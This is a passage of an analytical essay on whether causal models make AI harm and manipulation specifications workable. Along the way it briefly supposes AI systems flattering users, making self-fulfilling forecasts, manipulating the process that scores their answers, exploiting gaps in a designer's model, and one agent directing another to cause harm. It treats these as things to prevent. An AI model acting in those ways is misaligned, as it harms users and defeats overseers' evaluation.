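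The basic formula of Richens and colleagues is even more stable, because it holds no other variables fixed. By the same lemma, conservative additions don't change the harm it calculates, as long as the utility function and the probabilities of the background factors stay the same. The first premise is therefore false of this formula if the models differ only in how much detail they include, though it remains true if they differ in the default.

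But a stable verdict can be a bad one. Suppose the company also runs auditing software that logs every deletion. If the log showed a deletion that hadn't happened, the software would open a sealed archive and restore the file. The log is accurate, so this never happens. A critic of the company then adds a variable for the log entry to the model. If we hold the entry at its actual value and remove the deletion, the log shows a deletion that didn't happen, so the software restores the file. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the deletion therefore caused the loss. If the default is that the user has the file, the assistant strictly harmed the user, and no conservative addition to the model can reverse that verdict.

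A normality ordering would block this accusation, because a log entry for a deletion that never happened is abnormal. But the verdict on Batman depends on a similar contingency, in which the cannonball hits him while he is alive and doesn't kill him. If the ordering excludes every case in which an added variable doesn't follow its equation, the heart attack no longer counts as the cause of his death.

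Rosenberg and Glymour make this point using the example of Suzy and Billy. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, the modeller has to suppose a world in which she doesn't throw and Billy does, but his rock doesn't hit. But in the story, Billy never misses. If that world is abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause on its own. Halpern answers in the book that this world "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour summarise his reasoning as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". They have a point, because Halpern needs a reason for the normality ranking other than the verdict it produces.

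The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Under the definition of harm that relies on actual causation, somebody still has to decide which contingencies to take seriously, and that decision can determine whether the system caused harm. Endless alternation doesn't threaten either definition.

### Rules for choosing a model

Read literally, the second premise is true. The model is an input to the definition, and Halpern says that the definition is silent on what makes one model better than another. But people can also criticise a model by standards that aren't part of the specification. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several:

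- If two events compete as the cause, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a dispute over whose bullet killed someone, this could be the side on which the bullet entered.
- Different variables shouldn't be logically linked. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't both be variables, because nobody could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes".
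- The values of one variable should exclude one another. A single variable for whether Suzy's or Billy's rock hits the bottle leaves out the cases in which both do or neither does.
- A variable shouldn't presuppose the event that the modeller is asking about. If a variable records whether Jones dies just before his eightieth birthday or lives on, both values presuppose that he was born, so the model can't show that his birth caused his death.
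- Events at different times may need different variables. A careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and if he goes he will start a fire. With only one variable for "forest fire", he camps only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if he camps. The equations have no solution.

These rules exclude some models that a developer might otherwise use. A recommender's posts change a user's opinion, which then affects which posts the system shows next. Under the last rule, the model needs separate variables for the user's opinion before and after they see the posts. A model with one variable for "influences the user" and another for "manipulates the user" breaks the rule against logical links, since nobody can manipulate a user without influencing them.

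The rules still leave more than one acceptable set of variables, partly because physical facts may not settle the choice. Halpern discusses a bulb that lights if a switch points left and battery A is charged, or if the switch points right and battery B is charged. Both batteries are charged and the switch points right. Battery A seems irrelevant, but under the 2005 definition its charge is a cause of the light, because the light would depend on it if the switch pointed left. Halpern excludes battery A by adding two variables, one for each way of lighting the bulb. He also gives another story with an equivalent equation, in which adding a different pair of variables makes battery A a cause. He grants that the first pair need not correspond to anything in the circuit, in which case no measurement of the circuit can justify adding them.

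Normality orderings give the modeller even more freedom. They are useful when a model has too many candidate causes. For example, if a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats Billy when he falls ill, a model with a variable for each doctor makes all 100 omissions causes of his continued illness. An ordering in which doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them rules out all but his own doctor's omission. But Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can use an ordering to deny any claim that one event caused another, by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that could support the claim.

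They answer that psychologists have learned a good deal about what people treat as normal, which includes what usually happens, what morality requires, what institutions allow and how organs or machines are supposed to work. In one experiment, a university department let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to do so. Participants were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's, even when the situations were otherwise similar.

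For an AI system, these standards can conflict. Suppose an assistant flatters a user about a business plan and the user loses money. Suppose also that most assistants on the market flatter their users, but the developer's own policy forbids it. To show that the flattery caused the loss, a critic needs to appeal to a world in which the assistant was frank. The critic may do this if "normal" means "in line with the policy", because frankness is then more normal than flattery. If "normal" means "usual", frankness is less normal and the critic may not appeal to it, so the developer could cite industry practice to deny that the flattery caused the loss.

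Moral standards don't remove the difficulty either. Halpern and Hitchcock cite a study in which people's views on abortion affected how abnormal they found poor care for a fetus, which could affect what they named as the cause of a miscarriage. If a modeller builds moral norms into the ordering, moral disagreement therefore affects both the choice of default and the judgement about causes.

The second premise overstates the problem if it means that any model is as good as any other, but it is correct that the available rules allow several models. Halpern and Hitchcock end by calling for far more work on such rules before people use causal models in applications, and Halpern later repeated their view that building a good model is "more of an art than a science".

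### When a problem becomes smaller

Moving a problem can be a way of solving it. A surveyor can find the area of an irregular field by dividing it into triangles and measuring their sides, which replaces the original problem with the easier one of measuring lengths. According to the third premise, nothing comparable happens with causal specifications.

A causal specification reduces the alignment problem if someone can choose the model without already being able to judge the system's behaviour. Otherwise it only moves the problem. For example, Halpern considers a model of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. A modeller could identify Suzy as the cause by giving the bottle three possible states: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. Halpern says this "borders on cheating", because the modeller has to know the cause before assigning the value. A diagram with a variable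 for "the user has been manipulated" would have the same fault, because only someone who could already recognise manipulation could use it to test for control incentives.

We can judge how far a specification has reduced the alignment problem by asking how many modelling choices remain, whether they are easier to settle than the original question, and whether the verdicts agree across the models not yet ruled out.

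MONA's training procedure leaves the modeller few choices. Path-specific objectives leave a choice that is easier than the original question, since people who disagree about politics could still agree that a recommender shouldn't steer users' political beliefs. In the tipping example, the choice is no easier than the original question, because anyone who can say whether the waiter was entitled to expect a tip already knows whether the customer harmed him.

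If every model leads to the same decision, it doesn't matter that nobody can settle which one to use. The table illustrates this with the two treatments for the disease that kills half of untreated patients. It gives the expected harm of each action under three possible defaults.

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
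| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose an agent maximises utility minus harm (λ = 1), where utility is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either of two treatments. Whichever default the modeller picks, both treatments score at least 0.64 and withholding treatment scores at most 0.5. Two doctors who never agree on the default can therefore still agree that the patient should be treated.

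The choice of default can change which treatment scores higher. Treatment 1 scores higher if the default is no treatment or treatment 1, and treatment 2 scores higher if the default is treatment 2. With the default left open, the model therefore reduces the problem of whether to treat but not the problem of which treatment to choose. The argument that the alignment problem has only been moved can be right or wrong only about the model's use as a guide to a particular decision.

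This also means the argument is stronger against some uses of causal specifications than others. The developers of a system that recommends doses of one drug need only one default and one measure of utility, and they can consult doctors and patients about both. A general-purpose assistant might draft a will in one conversation and comment on a marriage in the next. These tasks differ in what the user is entitled to expect, in their variables and options, and perhaps in whose utility counts. The developers can't build all these models by hand, so they would need a general method for constructing a model of each situation. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Beckers and colleagues offer one for choosing the default. A system that could apply such a method would have to understand what people owe one another in ordinary life, which is much of what developers wanted from alignment to begin with.

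So the third premise is false as a general claim. It is nearly true of a specification meant to cover everything a general-purpose assistant does, but false for many narrow systems. The conclusion that developers gain nothing therefore also fails, and the argument has to be made case by case.

### When the developer picks the model

The modeller discussed so far is honest but uncertain. A developer with a product to release also has a reason to prefer a causal model under which the product meets the safety specification. Halpern warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and the complaint by Beckers and colleagues about tailored results applies even more to such a developer.

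Even a few open choices give such a developer several models to pick from. Three choices with two acceptable options each produce eight models. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of clearing an unsafe system. If the eight verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one model would clear it would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. The models share most of their parts, so their verdicts would not be independent and the true figure would normally be lower. But the developer can also search deliberately for a choice that changes the verdict.

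A developer's incentive to add or omit variables depends on the definition used. Under the definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues use, conservative additions to a model can never reverse a finding against a system, so a developer gains by leaving variables out. Under the 2005 definition with Halpern's assumption about normality, such additions can never lead to a new finding against a system, so a developer gains by including more variables. A regulator would need to know which definition applies before deciding whether to distrust small models or large ones.

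One remedy is to commit to a model before anyone knows how the system behaves, so that the developer cannot try one model after another until the system passes. But a model can favour its author from the start. Before Bob's crash, the maker of the autonomous car had already ruled out alerting the driver, so registering its model in advance would have protected the manufacturer rather than Bob. The system may also learn to exploit whatever the fixed model leaves out, as in the mobile game, where the designers' diagram had no variable for skill.

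A better rule might fix the variables, equations and default in advance but let anyone propose conservative extensions later. The developer couldn't change what the model implied about the original variables. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, these extensions could lead to a new finding of harm but couldn't overturn an existing one. Adding an option such as "alert the driver" would need a separate rule, because it gives an existing variable a new value, which a conservative extension can't do.

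Another remedy is to have someone else build the model. This removes the developer's influence but also much of the developer's knowledge. An outsider may not know, for instance, how a rating becomes a training reward. Outsiders can also have their own interests. The critic who added the log entry to the case of the lost file used an accurate model to accuse an innocent assistant.

It would make more sense to divide the work according to what each side can know. The developer could supply the arrows and equations describing the system, with evidence for them, while a regulator or the people affected chose the default, the utility and the delicate variables. This fits the distinction between testable choices and value judgements, but it is not obvious who should make assumptions about facts that can't be tested. If the developer decides how each patient's outcome with treatment relates to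 their outcome without it, it can assume that its drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

The remaining remedy is to pass a system only if it passes in every one of a set of models, so that the developer gains nothing by favouring one model. In the example with eight independent models, an unsafe system's chance of passing falls from 57 per cent to one in 100 million. But safe systems also become less likely to pass. If each model wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe systems, only 43 per cent pass all eight.

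In the treatment example, a sensible threshold matters as much as the set of defaults. A rule that allowed no expected harm under any of the three defaults would forbid everything, including doing nothing. If the limit is 0.2, both treatments pass under every default. Withholding treatment fails, because its harm is 0.3 or 0.4 when the default is one of the treatments. The set therefore closes the loophole that would let a medical system refuse to treat anyone.

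The problem has moved again, as a defender of the relocation argument will say, because somebody has to choose the set of models. But choosing a set is easier than choosing a single model, since parties who can't agree on the right model may still agree that each other's models are reasonable, and each can insist on including its own. They do need grounds for excluding models, or a critic could always add one like the model with the log entry and no system would pass. Halpern and Hitchcock's rules can help, because it is easier to show that a model is defective than that it is the best one. However, the model with the log entry breaks none of the rules about variables, so excluding it takes a judgement about normality.

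Agreement across models doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, either. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders a henchman to join him in shooting someone. Both shoot, and either shot would have been enough. Under the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, only the leader caused the death, because the victim would still have died without the henchman's shot, but neither man would have fired without the leader. Rosenberg and Glymour show that the henchman still isn't a cause whatever the probability that he obeys, and they call the result "morally intolerable". Suppose one AI agent directs another in the same way and both carry out the harmful act. The second agent's developer could truthfully report that the agent caused no harm in any of these models.

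## The argument that stated assumptions can be debated

A developer who leaves an option out of a causal model, or a critic who adds a misleading variable, at least has to put that choice in writing, where an opponent can attack it. Defenders of causal specifications see this as their main advantage. Their case, again in a reconstructed form, runs as follows:

1. Every specification of harm or influence rests on assumptions about causes, interests and comparisons.
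2. A causal specification states these assumptions.
3. People notice, contest and correct stated assumptions more often than unstated ones.
4. So it is a merit of causal specifications that their verdicts depend on the model.

Beckers and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They accept that a causal model doesn't by itself settle whether harm occurred, and that people can dispute how the modeller built it. But they hold that such a debate "cannot even be had" until someone makes the causal structure explicit. Their analysis of Bob's crash, for example, is meant to formulate precisely what he and the manufacturer disagree about, not to resolve their dispute.

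The claim that explicit models improve debates about harm is defensible, but the literal claim that such debates require them is too strong. Bradley argued about Batman's heart attack and the cannonball without equations, and courts argue about harm every day.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) claim a similar benefit in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they describe diagrams of proposed AI designs as "surfacing many background assumptions". Two of the designs sound alike in words, because in both the system learns what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback the person gives. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the preferences determine the reward directly, and the system has to infer them from the person's behaviour. The arrows in the diagrams show this difference and why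 it matters, since corrupted feedback would corrupt the reward only in reward modelling.

The first premise is close to true. Applying a rule against harming or manipulating people requires causal assumptions, although applying a rule that forbids a particular string of text does not. But the conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. If all three premises are true, the merit is that the dependence is visible. A specification that gave equally good verdicts with fewer open modelling choices would be better.

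### What a causal model leaves unstated

How much a causal specification must state depends on the criterion it uses. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues requires a full structural causal model, but the graphical test for incentives requires only a diagram, which omits the equations and the probabilities of the background factors. For example, if a yes-or-no variable has three yes-or-no causes, 218 different equations use all three, and all of them have the same diagram of three arrows. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025), a guide to causal inference, recommends drawing a diagram where possible but warns that no diagram can show every kind of assumption.

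Even the assumptions that a diagram does contain are easy to overlook, because the strongest ones are made by leaving arrows out. An arrow allows a direct effect of any size, whereas a missing arrow means that there is none. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health research articles that reported using causal diagrams. The typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables leave room for 66 arrows, so a diagram of that size makes 37 claims that one variable has no direct effect on another. Only 37 per cent of the diagrams included any unobserved variables.

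One of the diagrams by Everitt and colleagues had a gap of this kind. Suppose a question-answering system forecasts a company's share price, and traders believe it. A forecast of collapse can then cause the collapse, so a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it. In the diagram, no path runs from the answer through the actual state of the world to the reward, and Everitt and colleagues concluded that this design removed the incentive.

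A reader disagreed, asking what prevents the system from manipulating the automated process that scores the answers and why anyone should think that process measures the right quantity. One of the diagram's authors agreed that the argument was valid only if the system could not manipulate the process and the process measured the right quantity. Neither assumption appeared in the diagram, just as skill was missing from Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game. But the claim that the incentive had vanished was precise enough for a reader to see what would make it false.

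A model can also be too large to debate. One with 1,000 variables can have up to 499,500 arrows. A computer could trace every path in it, but no person could judge whether each missing arrow should be missing. People make mistakes with far smaller diagrams. When Tennant and colleagues first extracted their data, they miscounted the variables or arrows in 39 per cent of the diagrams, and errors were more common in larger ones. Miscounting arrows differs from misunderstanding them, but a reader who can't reliably count the arrows is unlikely to have checked them all. A causal model extracted from a capable AI system would formally satisfy the second premise but be useless for debate unless somebody could summarise it, which would require new choices about what to leave out.

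### How medical researchers use their diagrams

Epidemiology has the largest body of evidence on whether people check others' stated causal assumptions. Researchers who can't run an experiment draw diagrams to identify and adjust for confounders, the common causes of the treatment and the outcome.

Many articles that use causal diagrams do not show them. In Tennant and colleagues' sample of articles from 1999 to 2017, 62 per cent made a diagram available, 49 per cent reported the variables it implied adjusting for, and 21 per cent stated the causal effect to be estimated. Only eight articles cited evidence for any of the arrows in their diagrams.

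None of the 234 articles reported checking the diagram against the data, although this is often possible without collecting new data. Suppose a diagram has only two arrows, one from exercise to weight and one from weight to blood pressure. It implies that exercise and blood pressure are unrelated among people of the same weight. If the data show a relationship, something is missing from the diagram.

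More recent papers in leading journals have similar problems. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. About 70 per cent of the diagrams came with no stated evidence for their arrows. In 54 per cent of cases, the adjustments in the published analysis differed from those the diagram called for. Some researchers lacked data on a confounder they had drawn. Others adjusted for extra variables, including, in seven studies, variables that were not in the diagram.

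Deng and Du could detect the mismatches only because the researchers had published their diagrams, which supports the claim that stated assumptions are easier to check. But these papers had already passed peer review at leading journals, so stating the assumptions had not been enough to get the mismatches corrected. Deng and Du did not investigate whether the mismatches changed any study's results, and neither review compared papers with diagrams to similar papers without them. Tennant and colleagues say that researchers still dispute whether diagrams make estimates more accurate, but that the benefits for transparency are harder to deny.

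There is better evidence that drawing a diagram helps people notice what they have left out. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a project in which health researchers based one set of diagrams on published studies and another on discussions with experts in the field. The two sets shared several confounders, but each also contained some that the other lacked. These omissions became visible because two groups had worked from different sources, so a developer who draws one diagram alone would not get the same benefit.

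### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, the organisers give several teams the same data and question, then compare their answers. Such studies can show whether people disagree less when they state more of their assumptions.

In the best known study of this kind, *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams investigated whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias.

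Two sociologists later reanalysed the data and argued that the teams had answered at least four different questions. Some teams asked only whether darker-skinned players received more red cards, while others asked about the direct effect of skin tone after allowing for things such as a player's position. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.45 across all the teams, but 0.10 among the ten that had clearly asked about the direct effect. The sociologists then drew a causal diagram for that question and ran all 486 analyses they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

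This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because much of the disagreement disappeared among teams that had the same causal question in mind. But the sociologists identified the ten teams after the fact, and they alone decided which analyses were reasonable. They also couldn't tell whether to adjust for a player's club. A club may teach an aggressive style of play, but discrimination and a record of red cards may also affect which club a player can join. Adjusting for the club lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12. They warned that even consistent results could be wrong, because unmeasured factors, such as the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch, could plausibly explain the whole effect.

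Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, directly tested the effect of stating more assumptions. They had 146 teams estimate how a US immigration programme had affected full-time employment among the people eligible for it. Each team did the task three times, and in the first round could design the study as it liked. In the second round the organisers specified exactly whom to count as affected and whom to compare them with. In the third they also supplied data they had already cleaned.

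| Round | What the organisers fixed | Range of the middle half of estimates | Range of the middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and data source | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| 2 | Also the comparison | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | 0 |

Specifying the comparison made the samples much more alike but did not bring the estimates closer together. The main reason was that only 20 to 25 per cent of the teams followed the specified definition exactly. The definition included veterans, for instance, but a few teams wrote code that selected non-veterans, perhaps because they misread the database's numeric codes for the two groups. Even the improvement in the third round was not statistically significant.

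A causal safety specification could fail in the same way. It might state a sensible default while the code that calculates harm uses a different one. A reader who checked only the stated model would not find the error.

The study's organisers also tested peer review by randomly assigning two thirds of the researchers to review each other's work in pairs after each round. Review had no detectable effect on how much the results differed. However, the researchers did not have to satisfy their reviewers, and most chose not to revise anything. The result therefore shows only that criticism has little effect when authors are free to ignore it, as a company that publishes its model voluntarily also is.

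Researchers can run such studies on a much larger scale by using AI systems as the analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. Their instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the analyst to search for a supporting result. Analysts who were encouraged to search for support were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to report it, depending on the dataset.

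One of the four models, given separate instructions, audited every run and rejected about a third. It rejected 57 per cent of the runs under the most leading instructions and 21 per cent under the most sceptical ones, so having a stated target helped the auditor catch abuses. But the instructions still influenced the conclusions of the runs that passed. This makes it more serious that a developer can pick a favourable model, because they could now generate hundreds of defensible analyses with little effort. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions and the full range of results.

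*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 457 researchers who reanalysed claims from 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses produced nearly the same size of effect as the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion and only 2 per cent reached the opposite one. For a specification that has to return only "safe" or "unsafe", agreement on conclusions matters more than agreement on figures. But if the specification sets a numerical limit on expected harm, a small difference in the figures can change the verdict.

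None of these studies had some teams draw causal diagrams and others work without them. *Let's DAG in*, which recommends diagrams to researchers in behavioural ecology, argues that they help a reviewer tell a statistical mistake from a disagreement about how the world works. It also suggests that diagrams would have reduced the disagreement in a study of 174 teams whose results sometimes pointed in opposite directions. Both claims are plausible, but the second has yet to be tested.

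### Whether diagrams help people reason

Psychological studies of how people reason with causal diagrams have had mixed results. Mason (2012), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, asked participants to trace causal paths and think of alternative explanations, skills that a critic of a safety specification also needs. In the first of four studies, diagrams helped when the variables were abstract, but participants did about as well with a text when the variables had real-world meanings.

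In another experiment, undergraduates predicted the effects of different policies. Those who received a correct diagram made more correct inferences than those who received only a text or a tool for drawing their own. But on a later test with text alone, the students who had practised drawing diagrams did best. This might be a reason for a regulator to have its staff draw their own model before they read the developer's.

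In *How causal information affects decisions*, participants could use causal information about unfamiliar things, but in areas they already knew something about, it sometimes led them to worse decisions than no information. A follow-up, *Causal information changes how we reason*, suggests this is because people combine a diagram with their own beliefs and experience, and may choose worse when the two seem to conflict. It also cites earlier work in which participants did better when they saw only the relevant causal paths and worse when they saw additional ones.

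These findings bear only indirectly on the third premise, because the participants had to use diagrams that the researchers took to be correct, whereas a reviewer has to check a diagram for errors. Trusting one's own experience over the diagram is a weakness when using it but might help in finding its errors. Still, flattery, persuasion and everyday advice are familiar to everyone, so a reviewer of an assistant's causal model would be working in the sort of area where diagrams have helped least. The evidence on extra paths also conflicts with the advice to add every arrow that might exist, since a diagram that is cautious for the incentive test may be harder for people to criticise.

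### Counterfactual fairness

In machine learning, the longest trial of the explicitness argument has been the debate over counterfactual fairness. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed this definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* in 2017. A prediction about a person is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. Let A be group membership, x everything else that is known about the person, and Ŷ the prediction. For every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′, the definition requires that

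P(Ŷ_a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | x, a).

The modeller calculates this in the same way as the counterfactual answer about the lawn, with the person's group in place of the sprinkler.

One of their examples shows why the definition needs a causal model. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores group membership and charges more for red cars overcharges that group. To set a fair price, the insurer has to consider group membership when judging how much a red car indicates about a person's driving. A rule against using group membership would therefore leave the unfair price in place.

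The four researchers openly acknowledged the dependence on a model. They used two causal models to predict first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 law students. One model contained a hidden variable for the student's knowledge, and the other treated the part of each score that race and sex did not explain as a separate background factor. A predictor that used all the data had an average error of 0.873. The two fair predictors had errors of 0.929 and 0.918, so fairness reduced accuracy somewhat under both models.

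The difficulty is that nobody knows which model is right. Suppose members of a group score 10 points lower on an admissions test. According to one model, group membership causes the whole gap, so a university should add 10 points to members' scores. According to another, membership causes only 6 points, and the other 4 come from region of birth, which affects both school quality and the chance of belonging to the group. If the second model is right and the university adds 10 points, a member's adjusted score is 4 points higher than the same person would have scored outside the group.

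No such adjustment is exactly fair under both models unless the university gives the test no weight. But if the university accepts a difference of up to 2 points, it can add 8 points and stay within that limit under both models. The same four researchers turned this idea into a training method in *When Worlds Collide*, also published in 2017. It penalises a predictor under each of several causal models if its output changes too much when the person's group changes. They showed that a predictor can be approximately fair under more than one model at once. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, published in 2019 by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, including Kusner and Silva, shows how to calculate how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could be if the model omits hidden common causes of a given strength.

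The stated assumption that the modeller knows the causal model attracted criticism, which led within two years to tools that depend less on that assumption. Much of the criticism came from the researchers who had proposed the definition.

A later claim was also corrected, and the definitions were exact enough for anyone to check it. In 2023 Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness was basically the same as demographic parity, which requires the predictions for each group to have the same distribution and needs no causal model. Silva replied in 2024 that the equivalence does not hold. In the admissions example, a score based only on region of birth satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing a person's group wouldn't change where they were born. But if one group's members more often come from poorer regions, the groups' average scores differ, which violates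 demographic parity.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) has been much harder to resolve. A causal diagram with a variable for sex assumes modularity, which means that a modeller can change one causal relationship without changing the others. Sex must then be a trait a person has independently of everything it supposedly causes, such as how others treat them or which careers seem open to them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, no arrow can represent the relationship correctly, because an arrow runs from a cause to something separate from it. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically linked variables rests on a similar idea.

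To say how a person would have fared as a member of another race, we have to say what stays the same about that person. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue that this can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are. They recommend far more caution with such counterfactuals, especially when the stakes are high.

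In a 2024 position paper, *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus defends causal methods and argues that two attitudes are holding them back. Some scientists insist on using only correct models, while computer scientists prefer algorithms that need few assumptions and run without human judgement. He wants researchers to accept imperfect models that serve human purposes. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a causal model merely because it is incomplete. It is less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the arrow represents the wrong kind of relationship, because improving the model's accuracy would not address it.

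The debate has stalled over whether it makes sense to ask how the same people would fare as members of another group. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, published in 2025, still uses a fairness measure that depends on the answer. Researchers who think the question makes sense keep refining their answers, but the others reject these refinements as well as the original.

Stating the model therefore led to correction in disputes about mathematics or about how much an unknown factor could matter, but it did not settle what the variables mean. It still helped the critics Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say exactly which part of the method they rejected, because modularity is a formal assumption of causal models. They also proposed their own diagrams, in which the links show what a social category consists of. This supports making assumptions explicit more than it supports causal models in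 particular.

Their objection also applies to some variables that matter for AI safety. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a companion chatbot has an incentive to control how close its users feel to it, and draws an arrow from "conversations" to "relationship". Some of the conversations are arguably part of the relationship rather than a cause of it. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to change the relationship while holding the conversations fixed, and the definition of a control incentive requires that kind of intervention.

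### The costs of writing the model down

A formal model can make a conclusion look more certain than it is. If a developer reports that a medical system causes expected harm of 0.10, readers may not realise that even perfect trial data would be consistent with any value from 0 to 0.20. The statement "the treatment may kill some patients who would have recovered" would give readers less information but also less false confidence. The developer can avoid the problem by reporting the whole range and the assumption that narrows it to 0.10.

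Formal models also exclude people who can't read them, and those people may know the most about the default or the utility. For example, a waiter who has never heard of a structural equation knows what a missing tip means. One commenter on the 2019 diagrams of AI designs said that if readers need the accompanying text to understand a diagram, its author should perhaps just use the text. Translating people's knowledge into a model is also difficult. *Reflection on modern methods* reports that complex concepts can be hard to break down into specific, measurable variables, and that experts can't always agree on a single diagram.

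Some researchers have tried to include people without technical training. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a procedure that produces three diagrams, one each from published studies, researchers, and people who live with chronic pain. The researchers and patients first work in separate workshops, and at the end the organisers combine features of all three diagrams. This gives patients a chance to name causes that researchers haven't thought of. But in the feedback phase, the researchers comment on the patients' diagram. If a developer and its users followed the same procedure, the developer would comment on the users' account of how its product affected them.

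The hardest drawback to avoid is that people may debate only what the diagram contains. Bob could challenge the manufacturer's model because he knew that he might have swerved if the car had alerted him. A user whom an assistant has subtly influenced may have no such alternative in mind and may not notice anything missing from the developer's diagram. The most damaging objections to the game design and the forecasting system concerned things that nobody had drawn, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann objected to drawing the arrows at all. To find such objections, reviewers could ask the people affected, before showing them the model, to describe in their own words what the system did to them.

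## How written behavioural specifications handle the same assumptions

Even a rule in ordinary words, such as "do not manipulate the user", needs a default and a decision about which effects count. A written behavioural specification can state these choices or illustrate them with examples. Whoever applies it has to make the remaining choices. The best known public documents of this kind are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

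### How a text shapes a model

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses of behavioural specifications: in training, while a model is running, and in evaluation. During training, a grader, often another language model, compares the model's responses with the specification, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. While running, the model itself has to determine whether a rule applies to a request. Evaluators also check its responses against the specification.

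Each rule therefore has several readers, who may interpret it differently. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), ambiguous text produces inconsistent training signals, which leave a model more room to choose which value to prioritise.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth version on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest comparison of the new text with the previous one. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect it, and that the public version leaves out some details. Every principle has one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level principle. Only OpenAI can change system-level principles,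 and developers can change developer-level ones. Users can override user-level principles by explicit instruction, and context alone can be enough to override a guideline. OpenAI wants as many principles as possible to be guidelines, to give users freedom and avoid paternalism.

The new version groups the principles under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens this to Anthropic's approach, in which a written constitution of principles guides a model's behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the two approaches have if anything grown further apart, because OpenAI's document still consists of rules of action whereas Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. That difference affects how much a model has to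 work out for itself. A rule names the conduct it covers, so a reader can at least ask which default it assumes, whereas a model that tries to act as a person of good character would must first work out what the waiter was entitled to expect.

### Defaults, paths and options in ordinary words

OpenAI's red lines on harm need no default, because a response can cross them whatever would have happened otherwise. They forbid uses of its models such as developing weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. Beyond these limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

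Limiting a rule to foreseeable consequences settles one dispute between the formal definitions of harm. Batman could not have known that keeping his golf clubs would expose Robin to a thief, so such a rule doesn't count the robbery against him, although Beckers and colleagues' definition does. But an action's consequences are what it changes compared with some alternative, and "foreseeable" doesn't specify which alternative to use.

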